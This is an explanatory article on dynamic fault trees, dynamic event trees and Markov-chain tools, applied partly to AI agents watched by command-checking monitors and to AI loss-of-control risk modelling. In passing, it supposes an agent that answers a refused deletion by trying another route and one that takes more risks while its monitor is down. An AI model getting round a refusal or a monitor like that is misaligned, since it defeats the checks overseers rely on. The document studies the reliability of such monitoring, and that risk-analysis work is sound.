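# Dynamic fault trees and dynamic event trees for AI failures that unfold over time

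## Fault trees, event trees and what they leave out

Fault trees and event trees are diagrams for estimating how likely an accident is. Both break the accident into simpler events, attach a probability to each, and combine the probabilities by fixed rules. Engineers call this practice probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and use it for nuclear plants, aircraft, spacecraft and chemical works. Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both diagrams to estimate the probability of catastrophe in a complex machine. The commission also published a textbook, the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

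Ordinary fault trees and event trees do not represent time. Dynamic fault trees add gates whose output depends on the order in which parts fail, and dynamic event trees let a simulator generate the accident sequences. Whether either suits AI agents is an open question. An agent is an AI model that acts in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action, sometimes for hours. When a run goes wrong, the failure usually develops over time. For example, the agent may make a mistaken assumption early on and build on it over several steps. The mistake may be corrected, and a person may check on the run before or after the damage occurs.

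### One lost file, drawn twice

Suppose a company lets an agent tidy a shared drive in one-hour runs. The company permanently loses a file if the agent issues a command that deletes the wrong file, the program that screens commands fails to stop it, and no backup exists. The invented probabilities for one run are 0.02 for the wrong command, 0.1 for the failed check and 0.05 for the missing backup.

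A static fault tree works backward from the loss. At the top stands the top event, "file lost for good". Beneath it stand the basic events, the failures that the analyst does not break down any further. Gates join the two levels. The output of an AND gate occurs if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. If the inputs are independent, the arithmetic is short:

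P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃  and  P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The file is lost only if all three failures occur, so its tree is a single AND gate. The top event has probability 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or one run in ten thousand. For more detail, an analyst could split the missing backup into "the backup job never ran" (0.03) or "the copy is corrupt" (0.02). An OR gate over those two gives 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, which is again about 0.05.

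This calculation assumes that the events are independent. *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, gives the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The correct result is 0.1, but multiplying the inputs gives 0.01. Something close to this can easily happen with agents. If the same language model both issues the commands and screens them, whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. If the check shares all of the agent's blind spots, the chance of losing the file is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, ten times the figure from the tree.

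An event tree instead moves forward from an initiating event, here the wrong command, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether the safeguard works.

| What follows the wrong command | Calculation | Probability per run |
|---|---|---|
| The check blocks it | 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.018 |
| The check misses it, but a backup exists | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.0019 |
| The check misses it and no backup exists | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0001 |

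The bottom row matches the fault tree. The event tree adds the milder outcomes, including the near miss in the middle row. As Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, analysts usually combine the diagrams. The event tree lays out the sequence of events, and a fault tree for each branching point gives the probability that the safeguard there fails.

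### The same events in another order

Now suppose the check is a separate program, its 0.1 is the chance that it crashes at some point during the hour, and it stays down after a crash. The drive has no backup that day. In one run, the check crashes at minute 10 and the agent issues the wrong command at minute 40, so the file is lost. In another run, the agent issues the wrong command at minute 10 and the check blocks it before crashing at minute 40, so nothing is lost.

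Both runs contain the same failures, so the fault tree gives the same result for both, a lost file. Ruijters and Stoelinga define a static tree as a function that takes the set of failed basic events and returns 1 or 0 for each gate. A set has no order, so the tree cannot record whether a failure happened at minute 10 or minute 40. An event tree has a sequence, but the analyst fixes it when drawing the columns, and the product of the probabilities is the same whichever column comes first.

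Good analysts routinely get around this by rewording the basic event as "the check is down when the wrong command arrives". The tree is then correct, but the event's probability is no longer 0.1. If the crash and the command are equally likely to come first, the probability is about 0.05, and someone has to work that out from the timings, outside the tree.

Standard fault trees leave out duration as well as order. Duration matters because a check that is down for two minutes creates far less exposure than one that is down until evening. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a related distinction on an oil platform. A burst pipe starts a spill, while an emergency valve stuck open only fails to prevent one and may stay stuck for a long time. The tree joins the two with a plain AND gate, which doesn't record this difference.

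In the simplest static fault tree, each part can fail once within a fixed period and then stays failed. A standard extension gives each part its own repair time, provided that repairing one part does not affect the others. The basic events also have fixed probabilities, whereas real failure rates change with circumstances. For example, a check may crash more often under heavy load, and an agent whose deletion request is refused may try to make the same deletion another way.

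### Hazard rates and Markov chains

Putting time into the calculation takes a few standard tools. The hazard rate h(t) of a part is its chance of failing in the next moment, given that it has not failed so far:

h(t) · Δt ≈ P(failure between t and t + Δt, given no failure before t)

If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the time T until failure follows the exponential distribution:

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

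For the check, a crash rate of 0.105 per hour gives the probability of 0.1 used above for one hour, and 0.65 for a run of ten hours. A constant rate also implies that a check that has run for nine hours without crashing is exactly as likely to crash in the tenth hour as it was in the first. This may be a reasonable assumption for a simple program with random faults, but it is less plausible for an agent whose working memory fills up with its own earlier output.

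A Markov chain extends the idea from one part to a whole system. It consists of states and the rates of moving between them, under one condition:

P(next state, given the whole history) = P(next state, given the present state)

Three states are enough to model the deletion: "check running", "check down" and "file deleted". The system moves from "check running" to "check down" at the crash rate, 0.105 per hour, and from there to "file deleted" at the rate of wrong commands, 0.020 per hour. Wrong commands that arrive while the check is running do not change the state. Multiplying the probability of reaching "file deleted" by 0.05 accounts for the missing backup. Adding an arrow from "check down" back to "check running" allows for restarts, which here take two minutes on average.

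| Model of the lost file | One-hour run | Ten-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| Static tree, crash at any time in the run | 0.00010 | 0.0060 |
| Markov chain, crash must come before the command | 0.00005 | 0.0036 |
| Markov chain, check restarts after a crash | 0.0000034 | 0.000035 |

In this example, accounting for order changes the result by a factor of about two. Repair has a much larger effect, as the static figure is about 30 times too high for the one-hour run and 170 times too high for the ten-hour run.

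The static tree can be much more accurate with a better input, though. A check that crashes 0.105 times an hour and stays down for two minutes is down about 0.35 per cent of the time. With 0.0035 in place of 0.1, the tree gives 0.02 × 0.0035 × 0.05 = 0.0000035, almost exactly the chain's answer for one hour. As *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* (2015) concedes, nearly all real systems behave dynamically, but an analysis is often feasible only if it assumes they do not. The analyst then has to decide which static approximations are good enough. Ordinary trees work well where the parts, at least to a first approximation, do not interact over time.

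For agents, that condition is the doubtful one. If a refusal prompts the agent to look for another way to delete the file, the rate of wrong commands depends on what the check did earlier, and no single corrected number can represent that dependence. The Markov chain has a similar problem, because an agent's next action can depend on any part of its trajectory (the full sequence of states, actions and observations in one run) that is still in its memory. A modeller can always restore the Markov condition by treating the entire trajectory so far as the present state, but then hardly any two runs share a state, so the rates cannot be estimated.

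### Trees in AI risk modelling

AI risk modelling has taken up fault trees and event trees in the past two years. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) built a probabilistic risk assessment framework for general-purpose AI. It recommends event trees for reasoning forward from a capability to a harm and fault trees for reasoning backward from a harm to its causes. They estimate likelihood in broad bands because AI lacks the failure statistics that engineers have for pumps and valves. They warn that fault trees that map the failures of separate components can be insufficient, because an AI system can find failure paths that nobody drew, and they describe a "time-varying failure surface" in place of fixed component probabilities.

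Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, take a more quantitative approach. They calculate risk by multiplying how often someone sets off a chain of events, the probability that the whole chain succeeds, and the harm if it does. They break the probability of success into steps using "a process akin to Fault Tree Analysis", mostly for cyberattacks. One of their rules is to avoid steps where different outcomes would send the attack down different paths. This sensibly keeps the model small enough for experts to estimate, but it also excludes an agent that meets a refusal and tries something else. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method covers diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time.

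In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic AI company whose coding agents can change the company's software and infrastructure, and they rejected fault and event trees for the analysis. They argued that trees trace accidents to the failure of individual parts, and so miss hazards that arise from interactions, and that trees assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. The first objection applies to dynamic trees too, at least where nobody can say in advance how the parts interact. Yet the hazards they found with other methods include delays in monitoring and intervention that make otherwise valid controls ineffective, such as a 30-minute monitoring lag that is too long given how fast an agent acts. A model that tracks time can include such a lag. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization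 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise identifies control actions with the wrong timing or duration as especially hard to deal with, because humans and AI can work at such different speeds.

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance considered formalisms including fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams of which variables depend on which). They reached no consensus on which formalism suits which class of AI risk. One open problem was that current models are static. Most of them cover one attack path against one assumed defence, while a real attack can last for weeks as both sides adapt. In their own review of existing methods, separate from the workshop, Jackson and colleagues add that traditional approaches struggle with feedback loops.

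They write that time-indexed variables and explicit feedback are technically feasible but that each addition brings more parameters to estimate, and they do not conclude that everyone should build dynamic models. Five parameters have 10 pairwise correlations and ten have 45, and most current models assume the parameters are independent. Workshop participants also doubted that the available data justify greater complexity, since a detailed model based on little evidence can give a false sense of accuracy. This is the strongest practical case for leaving time out, and a dynamic method is worth its extra parameters only if it changes the answer enough to matter.

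For AI agents, that comes down to four tests:

- Long trajectories. A run may contain hundreds of steps, and the method must still produce a number when the count of possible sequences grows with every step.
- Compounding errors. An early mistake can make later mistakes more likely, so the model needs failure rates that depend on what has already gone wrong.
- Recovery. Agents sometimes notice and undo their own errors, and people restore files. The model has to let the system return to a sound state, and to count how long that takes.
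- The race with human detection. A reviewer who finds the wrong deletion after the last backup has expired is no use. What matters is the probability that the time to detection, plus the time needed to act, is shorter than the time to harm.

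## Order-dependent gates, shown on a computer with backup power

A small system shows why the extra gates of a dynamic fault tree are useful. *One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018) starts with a computer that fails if its memory fails, or if it loses both mains power and a backup supply. The static tree is an OR gate whose inputs are the memory and an AND gate that joins the two supplies.

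That tree leaves out the switch that moves the computer from mains to backup. If the mains and the switch both fail, the order matters even when the backup supply works. If the mains fails first, the computer moves to backup, and a later switch failure makes no difference. If the switch fails first, perhaps weeks earlier and unnoticed, the computer goes down as soon as the mains fails.

*Dynamic Fault-Tree Models for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems* (Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd, 1992) uses the same arrangement of main unit, standby unit and switch, taken from a 1981 textbook. Engineers could already handle such cases with a Markov chain, but building one by hand was "tedious and error prone" for all but the simplest systems. Dugan and colleagues wanted engineers to keep drawing fault trees and have software build the chain.

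### The priority-AND gate

The computer's fault tree needs a priority-AND gate, which fails if all its inputs fail in order from left to right. With the switch on the left and the mains on the right, the gate fails only if the switch fails before the mains. If the mains fails first, the gate can never fail, and engineers call it fail-safe.

Let the switch fail at a constant rate a and the mains at a constant rate b, independently of each other. For the gate to fail by time t, the mains must fail at some moment x before t, and the switch must already be down at x. The mains fails around x with density b·e^(−bx), and the switch is down by then with probability 1 − e^(−ax). Adding up over every possible x gives:

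P(priority-AND) = ∫₀ᵗ b·e^(−bx) · (1 − e^(−ax)) dx = (1 − e^(−bt)) − b/(a+b) · (1 − e^(−(a+b)t))

The first term is the probability that the mains fails at all, and the second is the probability that it fails while the switch still works. With both rates at 0.001 per hour and a period of 100 hours, the formula gives 0.09516 − 0.09063 = 0.0045. An ordinary AND gate gives 0.0091, exactly twice that, because with equal rates either component is equally likely to fail first.

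When both inputs fail within a short period, the two orders are about equally likely, whatever the failure rates. A priority-AND gate with two inputs is therefore about half as likely to fail as an AND gate, and one with four inputs is about 1/24 as likely. Over a long period, the rates matter. Junges (2015), in *Simplifying Dynamic Fault Trees by Graph Rewriting*, works through a gate whose left input fails at rate 1 and whose right input fails at rate 2. The left input fails first with probability 1/3. Otherwise the gate never fails, so its mean time to failure is infinite.

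The gate is older than dynamic fault trees. In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Priority-AND Failure Logic*, Fussell, Aber and Rahl (1976) gave an exact method for calculating its probability and an approximate one that analysts could use without changing their techniques. They assumed, as the formula above does, that the inputs are independent, fail at constant rates, and stay failed.

Suppose each of the computer's four parts fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour. The power supply fails within 100 hours if the mains fails in that time and either the backup also fails in that time or the switch fails before the mains does.

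| Model | Power supply fails | Whole computer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Static tree without the switch | 0.0091 | 0.103 |
| Static tree, switch may fail at any time | 0.0173 | 0.111 |
| Dynamic tree, switch must fail before the mains | 0.0132 | 0.107 |

Leaving the switch out of the model underestimates the risk of losing power, and including it but ignoring the order of failures overestimates that risk by about a third. The differences almost vanish in the right-hand column because a memory failure alone stops the computer and is about seven times as likely as a loss of power. Order matters more in designs where no single failure stops the system.

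### The other dynamic gates

A priority-OR gate fails if its left input fails before any of the others, and the others need not fail at all. With two inputs:

P(priority-OR) = a/(a+b) · (1 − e^(−(a+b)t))

Here a is the rate of the left input. If the mains is on the left and the switch on the right, the gate represents a mains failure that the switch can still handle. The probability of such a failure over 100 hours is 0.0906. Adding the 0.0045 for a mains failure after the switch has failed gives the probability of any mains failure, which is 0.0952 when calculated from unrounded values. The gate comes from Pandora, Walker and Papadopoulos's separate work on temporal fault trees. Junges illustrates it with two computing devices that share a data line. If one device's network link breaks while its processor still runs, the device may send messages continuously and block the line for both,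 which engineers call a babbling idiot. If the processor fails first, the device stops sending messages.

A spare gate replaces a failed part with a backup, and fails when no backup remains. Xing (2022), in *Dynamic Fault Trees*, sorts spares by their failure rate while idle. The rate is zero for a cold spare, reduced for a warm spare, and the same as in use for a hot spare. Junges uses the barrier at a railway crossing, which has two motors. If both motors drive the pole, the extra one is hot. If it runs without load it is warm, and if it stays off until the main motor fails it is cold. For one main part and one spare that both fail at rate λ in use, with the spare failing at c·λ while idle, the results are:

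P(cold spare) = 1 − e^(−λt) · (1 + λt)

P(warm spare) = 1 − [(1+c) · e^(−λt) − e^(−(1+c)λt)] / c

With a failure rate of 0.001 per hour over 100 hours, the failure probability is 0.0047 for a cold spare and 0.0069 for a warm spare with c = 0.5. Setting c to 1 makes the spare hot and gives 0.0091, the same as the AND gate. Treating a switched-off backup supply as if it were always running therefore roughly doubles the estimated risk.

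Dynamic fault trees also need a rule for sharing spares. Junges and colleagues describe a motorbike with two wheels and one spare wheel. When the front wheel fails, its spare gate claims the spare, so no other gate can use it. The spare also becomes active, which raises its failure rate from the idle value to the in-use value. If the rear wheel fails later, no spare is left for its gate to claim, and the motorbike fails.

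A spare gate claims its spare exclusively, which is right for a spare wheel but can be wrong for a backup power supply. Junges gives the example of a generator strong enough to supply two radios at once. In a tree with ordinary spare gates, the first radio to lose its own supply gets the generator, and the other radio fails when it loses its supply too. He shows a workaround, but it is hard to read, and its behaviour depends on details of how failures spread through the tree.

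A functional dependency gate has a trigger and a list of dependent parts. When the trigger fails, all the dependent parts fail, but their failure does not affect the trigger. In the computer, the trigger could be a flood that ruins both supplies. Suppose floods arrive at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, a tenth of the rate at which each supply fails by itself. The possibility of a flood then more than doubles the probability of losing both supplies within 100 hours, from 0.0091 to 0.0189. A later variant, the probabilistic dependency, passes on the trigger's failure with a fixed probability. It suits a switch that jams one time in five when it is needed.

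Dugan and colleagues used functional dependencies to compare designs for a parallel computer. The computer has sixteen processors, four on each of four network elements, arranged in four groups of three with one spare per group. It needs at least two working processors in every group, and a processor is lost if its network element fails. If all the spares are on one network element, every group still has two processors after any two elements fail, whereas losing two elements is enough to stop the computer if each element holds one spare. Spreading the spares out made the computer at least five times as likely to fail in a ten-hour mission. Keeping the grouped spares switched off until needed cut the probability of failure by about a third. Dugan and colleagues noted that this reduction was smaller than one might expect, because many failures came from another fault arriving while the computer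 was still recovering from an earlier one.

The sequence enforcer is easy to confuse with the priority-AND gate. A priority-AND gate allows its inputs to fail in any order but fails only if they fail in the specified order, while a sequence enforcer prevents them from failing in any other order. Junges gives the example of an electric pump that can short-circuit only after it has sprung a leak. With both rates at 0.001 per hour, the leak and the short circuit both occur within 100 hours with probability 0.0047, the same as for a cold spare. The probability for a priority-AND gate is slightly lower, 0.0045, because the short circuit can occur before the leak, after which the gate can no longer fail.

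| Arrangement of two parts | Failure probability over 100 hours |
|---|---|
| AND gate, or hot spare | 0.0091 |
| AND gate plus a shared trigger at 0.0001 per hour | 0.0189 |
| Priority-AND gate | 0.0045 |
| Priority-OR gate | 0.0906 |
| Cold spare, or AND gate with a sequence enforcer | 0.0047 |
| Warm spare, half the failure rate while idle | 0.0069 |

Junges credits Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd with introducing dynamic fault trees in a 1990 conference paper. Their 1992 paper defined the functional dependency, cold spare, priority-AND and sequence-enforcing gates and solved the trees with HARP, a program from Duke University and NASA's Langley Research Center. HARP lists the combinations of failures that leave the system running, makes each one a state of a Markov chain and solves the chain. The method assumed independent faults, constant fault rates, short missions and no repairs during a mission.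 Ruijters and Stoelinga describe dynamic fault trees as the most widely used extension of standard fault trees.

### Failures at the same moment

Dugan and colleagues defined their gates in words and diagrams. According to Junges, a formal definition followed only in 2000, in a paper by Coppit, Sullivan and Dugan, and several incompatible ones have appeared since. Coppit, Sullivan and Dugan returned to the subject in *A Formal Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2002). The trouble starts with simultaneous failures. Two independent parts with constant failure rates practically never fail at the same instant, but a functional dependency can make parts fail together, so that neither fails first.

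Suppose a priority-AND gate has the switch as its left input and the mains connection as its right input. Neither fails by itself, but a power surge, which occurs at a rate of 0.001 per hour, destroys both at once. The probability of a surge within 100 hours is 0.095. This is also the gate's failure probability if simultaneous failures count as the correct order. If they don't count, the gate's failure probability is 0, and if the calculation assigns an order at random, it is 0.048.

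For this computer, an engineer can see from the hardware that the tie should count, because nothing is left after the surge to make the changeover. But a program that solves fault trees needs one rule for every system. Junges calls the gate inclusive if ties count and exclusive if they do not. He shows that the choice limits what a modeller can build, since no combination of AND, OR and inclusive priority gates can reproduce an exclusive one. An exclusive priority-OR gate, together with AND and OR, can reproduce all the other priority gates if failures pass through the tree instantly.

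Ties can also arise without a trigger when one part feeds two places in the tree. *Verification Conquers Fault Tree Analysis* (Katoen, 2023) compares two programs, Storm and DFTCalc, on a tree with only two basic events. Part A fails at rate 0.1 and part B at rate 0.5. An OR gate over A and B is the left input of a priority-AND gate, and B itself is the right input. If A fails before B, the top event occurs. If B fails first, its failure reaches the priority-AND gate both directly and through the OR gate, so the result depends on which path the calculation follows first. Storm calculated a failure probability of 0.3935 within one time unit, and DFTCalc calculated 0.0175.

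Storm's result, 0.3935, is the probability that B fails at all, 1 − e^(−0.5), so Storm treated the OR gate as failing together with B and counted the tie. DFTCalc's result, 0.0175, matches the formula for "A before B", so DFTCalc counted only the cases where A failed first. The two results differ by a factor of 22, even though the tree is small.

A trigger inside a priority gate raises the same difficulty. Junges and colleagues consider an inclusive priority-AND gate whose right input, when it fails, also causes the left one to fail. If the calculation applies the trigger before evaluating the gate, both inputs fail together and the gate fails. If it evaluates the gate first, the right input has failed while the left one still works, so the gate becomes fail-safe. With both inputs' failure rates at 0.001 per hour, the probability that the gate fails within 100 hours is 0.095 in the first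 case and 0.0045 in the second.

Researchers disagree about when a shared spare becomes unavailable to other components. Junges and colleagues describe a main radio and a standby radio that share one spare battery. Suppose the standby radio's power adaptor fails while that radio is idle. Under early claiming, the standby radio takes the battery at once, so the main radio can't have it when its own adaptor fails later. Under late claiming, the battery stays free until the standby radio goes into use. Either rule may match a real procedure, since a technician might fit the battery as soon as the fault shows up or wait until somebody needs the radio. Junges and colleagues conclude that no single rule fits every use.

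A single event can also knock out two parts that share one remaining spare, and the tree does not determine which part gets it. Engineers call this a spare race. Often the result makes no difference. For example, if two radios lose power at once and only one spare battery is left, a system that needs both radios fails either way. But if the system needs only one radio, the result can matter a great deal, because the battery may go to a radio that already has a broken antenna.

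A modeler can settle a race by drawing the winner at random with equal odds, which gives a single probability. The modeler can also leave the choice open, which makes the model nondeterministic and gives the lowest and highest probabilities over all possible choices. Junges cites Merle and co-authors, who object to open choices because designers should make critical infrastructure deterministic. He answers that people do not always follow procedures precisely, and that some procedures do not exist yet at the design stage. Drawing with equal odds also assumes that the spares are interchangeable, which the tree does not guarantee. When nobody knows which part will get the spare, it is more honest to report a range, though a very wide range mainly shows that the model needs more information.

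The table gives the rules of three programs, as Junges and colleagues compared them in 2018.

| Disputed choice | Galileo | DFTCalc | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie in a priority-AND gate | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| How failures spread through gates | From the bottom up | In any order | From the bottom up |
| When triggers take effect | Before the gates | Mixed in with the gates | After the gates |
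| Spare gates inside other spares | Not supported | Late claiming | Early claiming |
| Choices the tree leaves open | Random, equal odds | Left open | Left open |

Junges and colleagues translated the trees into Petri nets, a modelling language for states and events. They used the same net for all these sets of rules, changing only the priority of the steps and how the net resolves conflicts between them. An analyst can therefore solve one tree under several sets of rules and see whether the answer changes.

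Some trees make no sense under any consistent rule, and Junges and colleagues exclude them as ill-formed. In one of their examples, an exclusive priority-OR gate fails if A fails strictly before B, and the gate's failure makes B fail. If A fails, the gate fails, so B fails at the same moment as A. But then A did not fail strictly before B, so the gate should not have failed.

Junges collected twelve case studies from the literature. Spare races could occur in two, and the order in which failures spread through the gates affected the results of two others, so most published trees seem to be unaffected by these disputes. But he warns that many of the case studies were small demonstrations of particular methods and may not represent the trees that engineers build at work.

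### A monitor that fails before the agent errs

In an agent run, a monitor such as the command check in the lost-file example has a role similar to the switch's. "The monitor failed before the agent erred" is a priority-AND gate with the monitor's failure on the left and the agent's error on the right. A priority-OR gate with the error on the left describes an agent that errs while the monitor still works. Junges discusses a very similar tree, in which a sensor should trigger a reset when a machine produces wrong data, but the reset never happens if the sensor has already failed.

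The priority-AND gate assumes that each input happens only once, which suits a fuse much better than an agent, which can err repeatedly. If the agent errs while the monitor is running, the monitor catches the error and the gate becomes fail-safe for the rest of the run. In reality, the monitor may crash an hour later, and then nothing will catch the agent's next error.

The size of the mistake depends on how often the agent errs. If the monitor crashes at a rate of 0.105 per hour, as in the lost-file example, and the run lasts ten hours, then at 0.02 errors per hour the gate gives 0.067, while the true probability of at least one error after a crash is 0.071. At two errors per hour, the gate gives 0.05 and the true probability is 0.63. The gate's result is lower for the worse agent because its first error is more likely to come before the crash, which makes the gate fail-safe. A sequence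 enforcer that lets the error occur only after the crash gives the correct probability in both cases, because at a constant rate earlier errors do not change the wait for the next one.

Writing the event this way also assumes that a running monitor catches every error. If the monitor misses one error in ten while it is running, the tree needs a separate branch for those misses. If the monitoring program rarely crashes, this branch may well contribute most of the risk.

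The agent and the monitor can also fail at the same time from a single cause. For example, a malicious instruction in a web page might mislead both the agent and the language model that checks it. The error then goes through unchecked, so the analysis has to count the tie as a failure. The rules of Galileo and Storm do count it, but DFTCalc's exclusive rule would drop a strict tie from the result without warning.

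The formula also assumes that a crashed monitor stays down and that the agent errs at the same rate whether or not the monitor is up. In the lost-file example, letting the check restart lowered the ten-hour figure about a hundredfold. An agent might also take more risks once nothing blocks its commands. A spare gate lets the rate change once, when a spare goes into use, but Junges points out that an active spare never becomes idle again. To represent an agent that errs more often while the monitor is down and less often after a restart, the model must let parts recover.

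## Computing a large dynamic fault tree for automated driving

The computer with backup power has only four basic events, so its failure probability can be written as a short formula. In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019) built trees with up to 114 basic events for self-driving cars. At the time, they knew of no larger dynamic fault tree of a real system. They worked with BMW, but the designs and failure rates are examples and don't describe an actual BMW car.

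After a fault, a self-driving car has to keep following a safe path for some time, for example ten seconds, instead of switching off at once. Engineers call such a system fail-operational. The car therefore needs a backup, and the analysis has to represent which computer is driving, which is idle and what failed first.

### Three designs for a car that must keep driving

All the designs share three functions. Perception combines data from cameras, radars and other sensors into a model of the traffic. Planning works out a path, and actuator management controls the brakes, the powertrain and the other actuators to follow it. The designs duplicate perception and planning in different ways:

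- Triple redundancy. Three paths each run perception and planning, and a voter discards any single path that is wrong. The system fails when two of the three paths fail.
- Nominal path plus safety path. The nominal path plans a comfortable drive, while a simpler safety path runs alongside it and calculates a range of safe trajectories. If the nominal plan falls outside that range, a checker hands control to the safety path.
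- Main path plus fallback path. The main path detects its own hardware failures and signals them to a switch, which then turns on the fallback path. The fallback path is off until that moment, so it is a cold spare.

A car that has moved to its safety path or fallback path is degraded. It still drives safely, but with fewer functions.

How well a path detects its own hardware faults depends on its grade under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. The grades run from QM, which requires no special safety measures, through A, B and C to D. Ghadhab and colleagues assumed that a path detects 60 per cent of these faults at QM, 90 per cent at B and 99 per cent at D. The nominal path has grade QM, the three redundant paths have grade B, and the safety, main and fallback paths have grade D.

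### Three layers of the tree

The tree for each design has three layers. The system layer connects the top event, the loss of safe guidance, to failures of individual functions. In the design with a safety path, the top event occurs if planning, plan checking or actuator management fails, and planning fails only if both paths fail. In the design with a fallback path, a spare gate replaces the AND gate over the two paths.

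In the block layer, a function fails if its computer fails, it has an internal fault, or it receives faulty input. Functional dependencies pass a faulty output from one function to the input of the next. They can also represent feedback loops between functions, which ordinary gates cannot do because a fault tree may not contain a cycle. The switch to the fallback path needs a priority-AND gate, like the switch to backup power.

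The hardware layer describes the computers, which can have permanent faults or transient faults that disappear after a restart. A fault causes an error if the detection mechanism does not cover it, or if the mechanism would have covered it but has already broken down. Ghadhab and colleagues model the second case with a sequence enforcer. A priority-AND gate would have the same flaw here as for an agent and its monitor, because one early fault would make the gate fail-safe.

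With their figures for a grade D computer, covered transient faults occur about once in the car's lifetime of 10,000 hours, and the mechanism fails at a tenth of that rate. The probability that such a fault gets through in that time is then 0.035 with the sequence enforcer and 0.026 with a priority-AND gate.

Engineers draw the system and block layers by hand, and manufacturers typically supply the hardware trees. A program joins the layers in milliseconds, using a list of which function runs on which computer. An engineer can therefore move a function to another computer and see at once how the results change.

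### From the tree to a Markov chain

The program Storm then computes the results in three steps. It first simplifies the tree without changing its meaning. For example, it removes unnecessary layers of OR gates, and it deletes a functional dependency if the trigger's failure already causes the top event.

Next, Storm translates the tree into a continuous-time Markov chain, in which a transition can happen at any moment. It starts from the state in which nothing has failed. From each state, Storm adds a transition for every basic event that can still occur, at that event's failure rate, and works out how the event affects the gates. The new state records what has failed, in what order, and which spares are in use. Storm repeats this until it finds no new states.

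Storm adds a transition for a transient fault only if the fault stops the system at once. Otherwise, the system returns to its previous state. This keeps the chain small, but it assumes that a restart always works and that no other fault occurs in the meantime. When functional dependencies took effect at the same moment, Ghadhab and colleagues used a fixed order, because the order did not affect their results.

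The last step is to query the chain. If p(t) lists the probabilities of all the states at time t, and Q is the table of transition rates, then:

dp(t)/dt = p(t) · Q

Adding up the probabilities of the failed states at 10,000 hours gives the probability that the system fails within its lifetime. Other queries count only failures reached by a particular route, such as those where the car fails without being degraded first.

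The main obstacle is the size of the chain. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations of working and failed, but 9,864,101 possible histories if the order of failures counts. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts, a problem called state-space explosion.

| Design | Basic events | All elements | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main plus fallback path | 57 | 170 | 385 | 1,985 |
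| Triple redundancy | 76 | 233 | 5,377 | 42,753 |
| Nominal plus safety path | 70 | 211 | 5,953 | 50,049 |
| The same with more sensors and actuators, two buses and five driving computers | 96 | 266 | 109,369 | 1,148,785 |
| The same with eight driving computers | 114 | 305 | 5,179,105 | 84,454,945 |

Between the last two rows, three extra computers multiply the number of states by 47. Still, 114 basic events have about 2 × 10³⁴ combinations even if the order of failures is ignored, so Storm's reductions had removed almost all the possible states. Part of the reduction comes from symmetry. Eight identical sensors have 256 combinations of working and failed, but the system's behaviour depends only on how many have failed, which can take just nine values.

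A solver can handle this chain's five million states because each state leads directly to only about 16 others, so it can skip the zeros in Q. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* gives an estimate that is too pessimistic here, in which the computation grows with the cube of the number of states and five million would be infeasible. On a computer with 8 GB of memory, Storm took 34 minutes to build the largest chain and 83 seconds to calculate the failure probability from it. The slowest measure took another 50 minutes.

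### Bounds from part of the chain

An approximate answer needs far fewer states. Storm can explore part of the chain and stop at some states without following them any further. These states form the frontier. Storm then solves the partial chain twice, once as if no frontier state ever led to a failure, and once as if every frontier state were already a failure. The true probability must lie between the two results:

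P(known failure) ≤ P(system failure) ≤ P(known failure) + P(frontier)

The bounds are certain because a real system that reaches the frontier either fails later within the period or does not. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that the program can keep extending the partial chain until the bounds are as close together as the user wants.

The computer with backup power shows how quickly this can happen, using the same failure rates and 100-hour period as before. After one failure, only a memory failure is known to stop the computer, and the other three cases are on the frontier. In each of those three cases, two of the three possible next failures stop the computer.

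| Failures explored | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.082 | 0.330 |
| Up to two | 0.106 | 0.118 |
| Up to three | 0.107 | 0.107 |

For the largest driving system, Storm explored 206,410 states, or 4 per cent of the total, and found the reliability to within a relative error of 1 per cent in 12 seconds. It can bound the mean time to failure in a similar way. For the lower bound it assumes that any further failure stops the system, and for the upper bound that the system stops only after every remaining part has failed.

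This works well when long sequences of failures are unlikely, as they usually are for good hardware. In the computer, the probability that three or more parts fail within 100 hours is 0.003. If an agent made two errors an hour for ten hours, most of the probability would stay on the frontier until the chain was many errors deep.

### Solving the tree in pieces

Building Markov chains only for the parts of the tree that need them also limits the state-space explosion. Gulati and Dugan proposed this method, called modularization, in 1997. Basgöze, Volk and colleagues built a modern version into Storm, which they describe in *BDDs Strike Back* (2022).

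A module is a part of the tree that shares no basic events with the rest. Storm finds the modules by walking through the tree once. A gate heads a module if the walk visits everything below the gate between its first and last visits to the gate. Storm solves each module that contains dynamic gates as a separate Markov chain. It then replaces each of these modules with a single basic event that has the same failure probability, which leaves a static tree.

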